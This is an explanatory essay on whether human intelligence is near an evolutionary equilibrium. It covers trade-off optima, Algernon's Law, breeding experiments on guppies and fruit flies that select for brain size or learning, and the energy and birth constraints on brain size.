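# Is human intelligence near an evolutionary equilibrium, and what would change if its limits were lifted?

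## What would it mean for human intelligence to be at an evolutionary equilibrium?

An evolutionary equilibrium is a state in which natural selection no longer moves a trait's average up or down under the prevailing conditions. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether human intelligence is near such a state, and the answer matters for efforts to raise it. If intelligence stopped rising because the drawbacks of having more outweighed the benefits, a drug or genetic change that raised it would probably have similar drawbacks. If it was still rising when people took up farming, or if the old drawbacks have since disappeared, large gains might be possible with only modest drawbacks.

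### Intelligence, fitness and selection

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common, such as defining words and mentally rotating shapes. Psychologists attribute this pattern to a shared factor called general cognitive ability, which is what "intelligence" means in most of the research on its evolution. The factor accounts for about 40 per cent of the differences between people's scores on a broad set of tests according to *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence*, and about 50 per cent according to *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*.

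An IQ is a test score, scaled so that a reference population has an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15. About two in three people score between 85 and 115. The scale ranks people and has no natural zero, so an IQ of 140 doesn't mean that someone is twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70.

In biology, fitness is the expected contribution of descendants to later generations, not health or welfare. Contraception lowers fitness, but many people are glad to have it. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) uses this example to show how far human values can differ from reproductive success.

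Selection acts on a trait when people with more of it leave more or fewer descendants than people with less. Under directional selection, the fittest individuals are above or below the average, and the average moves towards them. Under stabilising selection, the fittest are near the average. Birth weight is the textbook example of stabilising selection, because very small and very large babies have both died more often than babies of ordinary size.

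A trait responds to selection only to the extent that parents pass it on. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. *The total burden* puts it at 50 to 80 per cent for adult intelligence. This figure depends on the population and its circumstances, so it would change if schooling became more or less equal. It does not mean that genes supply 50 to 80 per cent of any one person's intelligence.

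Animal breeders predict how much a trait's average will change in one generation by multiplying its heritability (strictly, the additive part, which parents pass on) by the gap between the parents' average and that of their whole generation. Suppose that parents, weighted by their number of children, average a tenth of an IQ point above their generation, and that the relevant heritability is 0.5. The next generation would gain 0.05 points, which is too little to notice, but a thousand such generations, or about 25,000 years, would add 50 points if nothing else changed. Weak selection can therefore change a trait a lot in a time that is short by evolutionary standards, so if a heritable trait has hardly moved for much longer than that, something is probably keeping it from changing.

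### What can hold a trait still

Writers on the subject use "equilibrium" for at least four different situations, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The most familiar kind of equilibrium is an optimum set by trade-offs. A trade-off exists when improving one trait worsens another that also affects fitness. Bostrom and colleagues note that the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. Where food is scarce, this leaves less energy for the rest of the body. At some level of ability, a further gain would reduce fitness as much as it increased it. Selection keeps the average near that level by acting against both higher and lower ability.

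Mutation-selection balance can produce an equilibrium without any trade-off. Every generation brings new mutations, most of those that have any effect are slightly harmful, and selection takes time to remove them. The population therefore carries a standing load of harmful mutations, at the level where new ones arise as fast as selection removes old ones. So many genes help to build a brain that mutations have many ways to affect intelligence, an argument that *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* takes from the psychologist Lars Penke and colleagues. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* favours this account because higher ability seems to involve very few trade-offs. On this account, average intelligence is below the level that selection favours, and a person with fewer of these mutations would be both cleverer and fitter, whereas at a trade-off optimum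 any increase in intelligence would bring a loss elsewhere.

The benefit of a trait can depend on what everyone else is like. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if no mutant alternative can invade a population in which everyone already follows it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of peacocks. Peahens choose males with extravagant tails, so a male with a smaller tail fathers few chicks, although the species as a whole would do better if all tails shrank together. If human intelligence grew partly through outwitting rivals or attracting mates, its benefit depended on how clever the rivals were, and the stable level need not have been the best one for anybody. With culture, other people's abilities can instead be a benefit, since a capacity to learn is more useful where other people know more. In the simulations of *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger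 brains*, brain capacity and culture increased each other once a social species had enough ability to learn and enough useful behaviours to invent.

The remaining case is a local peak. Selection improves a population in small steps until every further small step would lower fitness, even though a very different combination of traits might be fitter. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the appendix as an example. Having no appendix might be safer than having one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to dangerous infection, so shrinking it gradually would increase the danger before reducing it. An engineer who could make several changes at once might reach a fitter combination that selection could not reach in small steps.

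These situations can coincide. A population may be at a trade-off optimum that is also a local peak, while harmful mutations keep most people slightly below that peak.

A trait can also stop evolving short of a fitness peak because the population has run out of usable genetic variation. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) models how females divide their energy between brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body as they grow, and recovers the adult brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the human scenario, the brain grows from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms over evolutionary time, even though the model includes no direct selection for large brains. Fertility depends on the number of ovarian follicles (which hold the eggs), and brains expand because development ties brain size to the number of follicles late in life.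 Evolution stops when no genetic variation remains in the direction that selection favours, which leaves the population below a peak but at the highest fitness that development allows. The model assumes clonal reproduction and rare, weak mutations, so it shows only that this could have happened. A shortage of variation is also not the rule for mental traits in other animals. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* reports ample heritable variation for learning in natural populations of fruit flies, most of it usable by selection.

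### Equilibrium with what?

Each of these states is relative to an environment. *The quick are the dead* summarizes experiments in which guppies bred for large brains tended to have fewer offspring than small-brained guppies but survived better around predators. The best brain size for a guppy therefore depends partly on whether it lives with predators.

A breeding experiment on wasps supports the same point about learning. In *What are the costs of learning?*, Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) studied a small species that lays its eggs in fly pupae. They let females feed on pupae for an hour on blue or yellow paper, and a day later released them in a T-shaped maze with one colour on each side. In four lines, the team bred from the females that had learned quickly, and in four control lines they chose mothers at random. Ten generations of selection raised the score for picking the right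 colour from 23 to 34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The wasps already had the genetic variation needed for this improvement, but ordinary laboratory conditions had not favoured it.

It is harder to tell what the faster learners gave up for their ability. The team found no significant difference in lifespan, fat reserves, body size, eggs or offspring. They then stopped selecting some of the lines, and 22 generations later those wasps scored above the controls but below wasps that had still undergone selection every six or seven generations. Liefting and colleagues interpret this as a slow return to baseline, and therefore as a sign of a small disadvantage that their measurements had missed. They may be right, but the lines under occasional selection could simply have kept improving, and scores varied too much between generations to follow a single line over time.

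A population may also be away from equilibrium because its environment changes faster than it can adapt, which Bostrom and colleagues call "lag". Even at equilibrium, its intelligence may be far below what physics allows. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* distinguishes anatomical obstacles to a larger brain, such as the width of the birth canal, from the constraints that physics would impose even if evolution got round those obstacles. A claim that human intelligence is at equilibrium concerns the anatomical obstacles and leaves open how close we are to the physical limits.

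### A toy model

A small piece of algebra makes several of these points exact. It is an illustration only, and nobody has measured its terms in humans. Let z stand for ability, on an imaginary scale that has a true zero, and suppose that

fitness = a·ln(z) − c·z

The term a·ln(z) is the benefit of ability. Because of the logarithm, each further unit is worth less than the one before: at ability z, a small extra amount adds benefit at the rate a/z. The term c·z is the cost, which rises at the constant rate c. Fitness peaks where the two rates are equal, a/z = c, and so the optimum is

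z* = a/c

If the cost c halves, for example because food becomes twice as easy to get, the optimum doubles. Doubling a, the payoff to ability, has the same effect. A population that had been at its optimum would then be well below the new one and under directional selection, even though its genes hadn't changed.

The peak is also very flat. A person whose ability is 10 per cent above z* gains a·ln(1.1), or about 0.0953a, in benefit but loses 0.1a, for a net loss of about 0.0047a. (A person 10 per cent below loses slightly more, 0.0054a.) If a were 0.2 and average fitness were 1, the loss would be about one child in a thousand. Selection acts only weakly on a difference that small, but people might care about it a great deal, since a 10 per cent rise in everyone's ability could matter for medicine, engineering or ordinary life, none of which appears in the formula. The flatness also slows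 evolution. Bostrom and colleagues cite a calculation in which a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations to spread from one in ten thousand to half the population. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, so a population can remain some way from its optimum for about as long as modern humans have existed.

Selection for greater ability stops where the extra benefit no longer exceeds the extra cost. The most important assumption left implicit in the formula is whether this happens because the extra cost rises or because the extra benefit falls. Suppose two populations both have their optimum at z = 1. In the first, each unit of ability adds 1 to fitness, but the total cost grows as z²/2. Halving that cost moves the optimum to 2 and doubles the benefit from 1 to 2. Removing the cost leaves no upper limit. In the second, each unit of ability has a fixed cost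 of 1, but the extra benefit falls steeply, as e^(−5(z−1)). Halving the cost moves the optimum only to about 1.14 and adds 0.1 to the benefit. Even removing the cost entirely could never add more than 0.2.

Lifting the limit would change one population greatly and the other barely, but an observer who saw only that both had stopped could not tell which was which. Evidence about why a population stopped is therefore more useful than evidence that it stopped. In González-Forero's model, human-sized brains evolve only if the returns to learning diminish weakly. He suggests that accumulated knowledge might have kept those returns from falling faster by giving skilled people more to learn. Arms races between rivals produce no stable human-sized brain in the model because the energy demands are too great.

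Falling returns to intelligence in the model don't show that returns are falling today. The model measures returns in descendants in the ancestral environment, where humans mostly lived by hunting and gathering. Beyond a certain point, a gift for algebra may have done nothing for a forager but still be very valuable in an economy that depends on calculation.

### The main positions

Those who think human intelligence is near equilibrium hold that any large and simple improvement would already have spread unless it had an offsetting disadvantage. Yudkowsky (1996) wrote in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage", though he allowed that the average might still rise slowly. Others believe that intelligence was still rising when civilisation began, and that many helpful variants have not had time to spread. Bostrom and colleagues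 ask of any proposed enhancement why humans have not already evolved it. They argue that some limits came from scarce food and dangerous births and no longer apply with the same force. Still others think human achievement depends much less on individual ability than on cumulative culture, the knowledge built up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, also give culture a leading role in the growth of the brain.

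## Why might evolution have stopped at our level of intelligence?

Evolution may have stopped at our level of intelligence because it has already had the chance to try the simple improvements. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky reasoned that the human brain had expanded recently and fast, so its main mechanisms had not had long to become dependent on one another. A mutation that improved one of them should not have been hard to accommodate. If a single mutation could make people much more intelligent, it should therefore have appeared and spread by now, unless its side effects outweighed the benefit. The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence later fades.

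The law applies only to enhancements that are both simple and major, and rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose that 10,000 people breed in each generation, and that a particular mutation arises once in a hundred million copies of a gene. These people carry 20,000 copies, so the mutation appears about once in 5,000 generations, or 16 times in two million years. Most new mutations vanish by chance even when they are helpful, because the first carrier may have no children or may not pass them on. The chance that a helpful mutation spreads is roughly twice its fitness advantage. A mutation that raised fitness by 5 per cent would have a one in ten chance of spreading each time it appeared, and about an 80 per cent chance of spreading at least once in two million years. With an advantage of 0.5 per cent, that second chance falls to about 15 per cent. The absence of a large, easy improvement is therefore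 good evidence that it had a drawback, but a small improvement could easily be missing by chance.

Yudkowsky allowed exceptions for combinations of changes that would each be harmful alone, which he thought engineers could design, and for changes that lower fitness but that people might accept anyway. He compared his law to Murphy's Law, as a rule that has exceptions but is risky for a designer to ignore.

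The law implies that a large, simple enhancement probably has a drawback, but not what the drawback is. Psychologists have suggested that some drawbacks arise within a single task and others arise because abilities compete with one another.

### When more focus makes people worse

Many tasks require deciding when to stop. An employer has to decide when to stop interviewing candidates, a forager when to leave a patch of berries, and someone solving a puzzle when to abandon an approach that isn't working. Giving up too soon wastes effort on constant switching, while persisting too long wastes time on approaches that have little left to offer.

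A small model shows how this produces a best level of focus. Suppose that t seconds spent on one approach bring a total payoff of

F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t)

so that most of the payoff comes early, and suppose that switching to another approach takes 5 seconds. The payoff per second, including the time lost in switching, is

R(t) = F(t) / (t + 5)

This rate is highest when the gain per second from staying a little longer has fallen to the average rate, which means F′(t) = F(t)/(t + 5). Substituting the formula for F gives e^(0.6t) = 4 + 0.6t, so t is about 2.9 seconds. Switching then yields 0.104 per second, compared with 0.075 for switching after 1 second and 0.067 for switching after 10 seconds.

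Suppose a drug makes everyone persist 2 seconds longer. A person who used to switch after 1 second does 39 per cent better, but a person who used to switch after 3 seconds does 9 per cent worse.

Experiments with stimulants have found a similar pattern. Amphetamines, Ritalin and modafinil (a drug that promotes wakefulness) tend to help people with lower initial scores, while people with average or high scores often improve very little or get worse. In 2005 Randall, Shneerson and File found that modafinil improved performance only among volunteers with lower IQs. Farah and colleagues reported in 2009 that amphetamine helped low scorers and hindered high scorers on a test of finding a word that links several others.

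These results are weaker evidence than they look. High scorers have less room to improve on an easy test. People who score unusually low once also tend to score higher the next time, with or without a drug, so the comparison depends on a good placebo group. Even if the pattern is real, it concerns alertness and persistence, which are only a small part of intelligence. In the model, cutting the switching time from 5 seconds to 2.5 raises the best possible payoff by about half, and doubling the speed at which an approach pays off raises it by about a quarter. Neither improvement makes anybody worse off. The model therefore gives a reason for evolution to settle on a moderate level of focus, but not for it to stop making people think faster. That would require faster thinking to have a disadvantage elsewhere.

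### Gains in one ability and losses in another

If two abilities use the same limited resource, improving one may damage the other. Suppose that they share a fixed amount of brain tissue and that each contributes the square root of its share to fitness, so that returns diminish. Fitness is then highest when they split the tissue equally. Moving a tenth of the tissue from one ability to the other raises one contribution by 0.067 and lowers the other by 0.075, for a net loss of 0.007. Moving four times as much tissue produces a net loss of 0.149, which is about 20 times as large. This is another reason the word "major" matters in Algernon's Law.

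Yudkowsky expected such losses from his own favourite proposal, to create specialists by using electrical or other stimulation to direct more neurons to one mental ability. He thought that a specialist would probably lose more than they gained, and that for our ancestors, being the tribe's best at one skill would not have made up for being killed by a predator. But a specialist who reached an unprecedented level of ability could still solve problems for everyone else.

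The human evidence for this kind of trade-off consists mostly of unusual cases. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces because he noticed every change of expression, so the same face kept looking different. One interpretation is that forgetting details helps people form general ideas. This is plausible, but it is based on one man, and whatever made his brain unusual could have caused both the strength and the weakness.

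Savants, who have an exceptional skill in one area and serious difficulties in others, raise the same problem. Their difficulties might be a consequence of their skill, or they might have a separate cause, such as a developmental disorder. The neuroscientist Allan Snyder has reported that savant-like skills can appear in healthy people when a magnetic pulse temporarily disrupts part of the brain. That fits the idea that some abilities suppress others, but a brief effect on a narrow task does not establish a general limit on intelligence.

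There is also some evidence of trade-offs between abilities in ordinary people. Those with a large working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, do better on many mental tests. But they often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore, and they recall fewer items from a list after their surroundings change. These disadvantages are minor, and general cognitive ability is evidence against such trade-offs. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, which would be unlikely if most differences in ability came from moving a fixed resource from one ability to another.

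The most disputed example concerns Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived mainly in central and eastern Europe. In 2006 Cochran, Hardy and Harpending proposed that medieval work in trade and finance had selected for intelligence in this population, and that this selection had also made certain inherited diseases more common, including Tay-Sachs and Gaucher disease. People develop these diseases when they inherit two faulty copies of a gene involved in breaking down fats in cells. According to the proposal, a single faulty copy helps neurons grow more connections. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended the idea in a 2016 Slate Star Codex post, *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor*, arguing that the mutations cluster in a few biochemical pathways and that Ashkenazi Jews are too genetically diverse for the mutations to have become common by chance in a small founding population.

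Later genetic research has weakened this defence. Genome sequencing indicates that Ashkenazi Jews descend largely from a medieval population of only a few hundred people. In a group that small, a harmful mutation can become common because one founder carried it, while overall diversity hardly changes. A population of 350 loses only about 1.4 per cent of its diversity in ten generations. The clustering of mutations in these pathways is harder to explain by chance, but several other inherited diseases common among Ashkenazi Jews don't involve them. Differences in average scores between groups can't show a genetic cause either, because groups also differ in schooling and circumstances. A direct test would compare carriers of the mutations with their non-carrier siblings. Neither the original proposal nor Alexander's defence relies on such a comparison, so this is at best an untested example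 of a trade-off.

### Breeding animals for larger brains and better learning

Breeding experiments provide better evidence, because researchers can select for one trait and see what else changes. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, started with three populations of 75 pairs of guppies. They could weigh a fish's brain only after killing it, so they let each pair breed first. They bred large-brained lines from the offspring of the 20 per cent of pairs with the largest brains for their body size, and small-brained lines from the offspring of the 20 per cent with the smallest. After two generations, the lines differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size.

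The team then taught females to find food beside a card with two or four symbols on it. When they removed the food and showed the fish both cards, the large-brained females chose the correct side more often. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring.

The biologists Healy and Rowe doubted that this showed better learning. The small-brained fish might, for instance, have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to connect the symbols with food. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013), the guppy team replied that every fish had fed throughout the training, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference for either number. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males were quicker to learn their way through a maze to a female. But the advantage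 does not seem to extend to every task. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, 96 females from the seventh generation had to keep reversing what they had learned, and brain size made no difference to their strategy.

Larger brains also came with shorter lives. For *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept guppies in separate tanks with plenty of food and no predators. The large-brained fish lived an average of 1,044 days and the small-brained fish 1,274, so a brain about 12 per cent larger went with a life about 18 per cent shorter. The difference appeared in all three pairs of breeding lines, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The team had already found that large-brained guppies have a weaker innate immune response, the body's general defence against infection. They suspect that building a larger brain leaves less energy for maintaining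 the rest of the body, but they had not yet tested this by measuring how fast the fish use energy.

A shorter potential lifespan matters little to a fish that a predator eats in its first year. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), the same group put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams and, after a few weeks, added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies. Thirteen weeks later, about 50 per cent of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 44 per cent of the small-brained females. Among males the figures were 38 and 40 per cent, which is no real difference. Large-brained males are more colourful, and Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that predators noticed them more easily, which would have cancelled any advantage from a larger brain.

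Fruit flies bred for learning also have disadvantages, although their brains are very different. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002), Mery and Kawecki bred flies for 51 generations in conditions that favored learning. Flies first encountered two places to lay eggs, one of which contained bitter quinine. Those that still avoided that place hours later, when the quinine was gone, contributed more offspring to the next generation. The flies became much better at learning which place to avoid. But in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki found that the larvae of these flies competed less well than those of control flies.

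The trade-off seems to work in the other direction as well. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) describes flies that became worse at learning as they adapted to poor food. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies selected for learning lived 15 per cent shorter lives than their controls. They also found that other flies, bred for long life, learned almost 40 per cent less well than usual when young. Because the link appeared in both directions, the shorter lives are much less likely to have been a coincidence. Selection for learning made no difference, though, to how many eggs survived to adulthood, how fast the flies developed or how well they withstood drying out.

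Experiments with other abilities and species have had mixed results. *The quick are the dead* summarises experiments in which flies bred for long-term memory coped less well with dry conditions, and male worms bred to learn smells died sooner but fathered more offspring. Liefting and colleagues bred wasps for fast learning and estimated that, at any given age, their risk of death was 22 per cent higher than that of the controls. The plausible range ran from 12 per cent lower to 69 per cent higher, so the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a shorter lifespan.

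These experiments show that breeding animals for better learning or larger brains can shorten their lives or reduce the number of their offspring. They do not show how large the corresponding losses would be in humans. Each tested either brain size or a narrow kind of learning, and the losses may differ between species. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the idea that larger brains require smaller guts, told National Geographic (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*) that she was wary of extending the guppy result to other animals and would like to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice.

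### Why are intelligent people often healthier?

If higher intelligence has biological drawbacks, we might expect intelligent people to have worse health. The biologist PZ Myers made a version of this argument against the physicist Stephen Hsu's proposal to raise intelligence by changing many genes at once. Myers compared the proposal to choosing every part of a car for speed, which would make the car fast but leave nobody wanting to drive it.

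Alexander's essay is mainly a reply to Myers. People with higher IQs tend to live longer, to be taller and fitter, and to have less heart disease, stroke and diabetes. By his account, someone with an IQ of 115 is 20 per cent more likely to live to 76 than someone with an IQ of 100. He cites a study that attributes 95 per cent of the link between intelligence and lifespan to genes. If genes that improve the brain usually damaged the rest of the body, people with higher IQs should tend to be less healthy and die younger.

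This is a serious objection, but a trade-off can exist within each body even when two traits go together across a population. Imagine one person has 10 units of some biological resource to divide between brain and body, and another has 16. If both divide it equally, the second person has a better brain and a better body. Yet each could improve one only by taking from the other. Differences in the total can come from childhood conditions, such as nutrition and illness, or from the number of slightly harmful mutations a person carries. If these differences are large enough, they will hide the trade-off completely.

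The genetic link between intelligence and lifespan may also come from behaviour, if genes that make people more intelligent lead them to smoke less and follow medical advice more carefully. A twin study would correctly trace the longer lives to genes, even if those genes did nothing directly for the heart or lungs. Foragers had no cigarettes or doctors, so intelligence would not have lengthened their lives in this way. Alexander mentions a way around this problem, which is to test whether intelligent dogs live longer, since dogs do not smoke or choose their own diet. When he wrote, the researchers who devised the dog intelligence test had not yet reported an answer.

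When researchers bred fruit flies for better learning, the descendants lived shorter lives. If the best learners had simply been the flies with the fewest harmful mutations, their descendants should have lived longer. At least in flies, differences in general health therefore do not explain all the variation in learning, and some of the variants that improve learning also shorten life.

Alexander also accepts that some trade-offs are likely. He suggests that the drawbacks of higher intelligence included greater vulnerability to infection or a greater need for food, which would do less harm in a rich modern country than in the past. In that case, the good health of intelligent people today would not rule out that such drawbacks once stopped intelligence from rising.

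Alexander's most useful suggestion is that a large increase in intelligence might be dangerous even if a small one is not. In his example, ten genes protect the heart, and each has a version that improves the brain instead. A person with one of the brain-improving versions still has nine genes protecting the heart and may be perfectly healthy, but a person with all ten could be in danger. Alexander says he knows of no reason to think that genes work like this. If they did, we could learn little about someone far beyond the normal range from studies of healthy people with IQs of 130 or 150. The correlations with health are good evidence that modest increases in intelligence need not be harmful, but much weaker evidence about very large ones.

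### Autism and schizophrenia

Yudkowsky expected most of the human brain's remaining evolution to be small adjustments, including some that made people less vulnerable to insanity. If a rapid increase in intelligence left the brain fragile, psychiatric and developmental conditions would be an obvious place to look for evidence.

Geneticists can look for such a trade-off by estimating a genetic correlation, which measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far the genetic variants associated with one trait are also associated with another. Large genome-wide studies have generally found a genetic correlation of roughly 0.2 between intelligence and autism, and roughly −0.2 between intelligence and schizophrenia. Common variants associated with higher test scores therefore tend to be linked to a slightly higher likelihood of autism and a slightly lower likelihood of schizophrenia.

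The autism result is what we would expect from a trade-off, but a correlation of 0.2 means that the genetic differences in one trait account for only about 4 per cent of those in the other. The result also concerns common variants, whereas rare mutations that greatly increase the likelihood of autism often lower test scores, which looks more like general damage than a trade-off. The schizophrenia result is evidence against the idea that higher intelligence brings a greater risk of psychosis.

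These correlations describe differences among living people, so they can't reveal a disadvantage that all humans share. Starr and Fraser (2025), in *A general principle of neuronal evolution reveals a human-accelerated neuron type*, looked for species-wide changes by comparing gene activity in the brain cells of humans and other mammals. They found that common types of neuron usually evolve slowly, perhaps because a change to them affects so much of the brain. But one very common type, which connects different parts of the cortex (the brain's outer layer), changed unusually fast in the human lineage. Many genes linked to autism became less active in these cells, and the pattern suggests that natural selection favoured the reduction.

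Starr and Fraser propose that lower activity in these genes helped human ancestors in some way but left the neurons more sensitive to further disturbance, which might explain why autism is so common in humans. They did not measure intelligence, and the benefit could have been something else, such as slower brain development in childhood. If they are right, a change in the human brain spread despite its disadvantage because its advantage was larger. Evolution would have stopped only if the disadvantages of the next such change had outweighed its advantages, and we can't tell whether they did by comparing humans with other apes.

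## How did energy, birth and wiring limit the human brain?

A larger brain uses more energy, makes birth more difficult and needs longer connections between its parts. These problems affect every human, and physiologists can measure them. Some are almost as fixed as laws of physics, while others depended on what our ancestors ate, how they walked and who helped them raise their children. All these problems mainly limit brain size, so they limit intelligence only as far as intelligence depends on size.

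### Energy

Communication between neurons accounts for 80 per cent of the human cortex's energy use, according to Scientific American. Each signal lets charged atoms leak across the cell's membrane, and the cell must then use energy to pump them back. The brain uses 3 to 4 per cent of resting energy in most mammals and about 8 per cent in monkeys and apes, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. In adult humans, it uses 20 to 25 per cent.

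An adult would need fairly little extra energy to support a slightly larger brain. A person who uses 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest spends about 300 of them on the brain. If the brain's energy use rises in proportion to its size, a brain 10 per cent larger would need another 30 kilocalories a day, or about a third of a banana. That could matter in a famine but would hardly matter under ordinary conditions.

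The brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy in childhood. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined scans of the brain's glucose uptake with scans of its volume, from birth to adulthood. At birth, the brain accounted for about 53 per cent of resting energy use in boys and 60 per cent in girls. The share peaked in childhood at about 66 per cent, when the brain used 43 per cent of a child's daily energy needs. Other figures for newborns range from 65 per cent in Scientific American to 87 per cent in *The significance of the subplate*, which relies on older work on the weight and energy use of organs. A newborn's brain is very large for its body, but it uses less glucose per gram than a five-year-old's, so estimates of its energy use based on weight alone are too high.

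Kuzawa and colleagues also found that children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains use the most energy, and that growth speeds up again as the brain's demand falls. Rough arithmetic shows why a larger brain might require slower growth. A five-year-old needs about 1,300 kilocalories a day, and the brain uses about 560 of them. A brain 10 per cent larger would use another 56, or more than 4 per cent of the child's food. Growing new tissue takes only 1 or 2 per cent of a young child's energy, so even stopping growth completely would not free enough for the larger brain. Slow growth must save energy mainly by keeping the body small, so that it needs less energy for maintenance while the brain's demand is highest.

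The match in timing doesn't prove that the brain slows the body's growth, because selection could also have favoured a long childhood for the extra time it gives children to learn. Experiments on guppies provide some support for the idea that larger brains slow growth. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, young females from the large-brained lines grew more slowly than those from the small-brained lines on the same fixed amount of food, but this may be because a larger brain takes longer to develop.

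Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 that the energy for a larger human brain came from a smaller gut. Like the brain, the gut uses a lot of energy for its weight, and it is small in humans compared with other primates. According to this proposal, called the expensive-tissue hypothesis, meat and other rich foods allowed the gut to shrink, which freed energy for the brain without raising the body's total energy use.

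The guppies with larger brains and smaller guts fit this idea, but mammals in general do not. Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After allowing for fat-free body mass, they found no tendency for species with larger brains to have smaller guts, or less of any other organ that uses a lot of energy. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* treats this as a refutation of the hypothesis. That seems too strong for humans, since one lineage can follow a pattern that mammals as a group do not, but it does mean that a larger brain doesn't generally require a smaller gut. Navarrete and colleagues did find that larger-brained mammals carry less fat. This may be because both help an animal cope with hunger, fat by storing energy and a larger brain by helping it find food.

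In 2016 Pontzer and colleagues reported that, after allowing for body size, people used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, which is more than the whole adult brain needs. This contradicts another assumption of the hypothesis, that humans use no more energy overall than other apes of the same size. Our ancestors may therefore have supported larger brains largely by obtaining more food and burning it faster.

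Help with children probably mattered too. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* describes Isler and van Schaik's proposal of a "gray ceiling", a brain weight of about 700 grams above which an ape species could not survive if mothers fed their young alone. Human brains weigh about twice as much, and in human societies fathers, grandmothers and others commonly feed children. The physical part of the energy limit is that neurons need energy to send signals. How many neurons a family could support depended on its food supply and on how many adults shared the work.

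### Birth

Human ancestors were walking upright at least four million years ago, about two million years before their brains began to grow much larger. Babies with larger heads therefore had to pass through a pelvis already adapted to walking. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named this conflict the obstetrical dilemma in 1960. He thought human babies are born helpless because they have to leave the womb before their heads grow too large.

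Labour is obstructed in 3 to 6 per cent of births worldwide, usually because the baby's head or shoulders don't fit through the mother's pelvis. Without medical care, this often kills the mother, the baby or both. Selection against obstructed labour ought to be strong, so why hasn't the birth canal become wider?

Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues (2016), in *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans*, explain this with a simple mathematical model. Let D be the size of the baby minus the size of the birth canal. While D is below zero, fitness rises with D, because larger babies survive better and a narrower pelvis supports the mother's organs better. Once D is above zero, the baby doesn't fit and fitness drops to zero. Fitness for a single birth is therefore highest right at this cliff edge. But D varies between births, so a population whose average was at the edge would lose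 half its babies.

The best average for the population is some way back from the edge. Suppose that fitness is 1 at the edge and falls by 0.1 for each standard deviation of D below it. If the whole population moves a tiny distance towards the edge, every baby that still fits gains fitness at the rate of 0.1, but some babies that used to fit no longer do, and each of those loses 1. The number lost depends on the height of the bell curve at the edge. Gains and losses balance when

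0.1 × (1 − f) = φ(m)

where f is the fraction of births already beyond the edge, m is the distance from the average to the edge in standard deviations, and φ(m) is the height of the bell curve at that distance. The solution is m = 1.7 and f = 4.5 per cent. At that point, selection has no tendency to widen the canal, even though one birth in 22 is a catastrophe.

Men make the problem worse because they carry genes for large heads and narrow pelvises but don't die in labour. When Mitteroecker and colleagues assumed that the sexes evolve together and that men keep benefiting from these traits beyond the point where a baby no longer fits through the pelvis, the rate of mismatched births in their model rose to 11.1 per cent.

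The first result is close to the real rate of obstructed labour, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has measured the slope of 0.1. A slope of 0.05 would give a rate of 2 per cent, and 0.13 would give 6 per cent. The model does show that difficult births could persist without an enormous advantage to a narrow pelvis, since the required selection is no stronger than biologists typically find in animals.

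The model also predicts that Caesarean sections, by removing the cliff, should make mismatches slightly more common. The rate would rise from 3 per cent of births to about 3.3 to 3.6 per cent after two generations. *New Publication* (2026), a notice from the Konrad Lorenz Institute (KLI) in Austria, reports support for this prediction from a comparison of Swiss births between 1896 and 1939 with French births between 2011 and 2013. But the comparison spans two countries and a century of improving nutrition. Better nutrition changes the size of both mothers and babies, so its effect is hard to separate from genetic change. Two members of the team had also worked on the original model.

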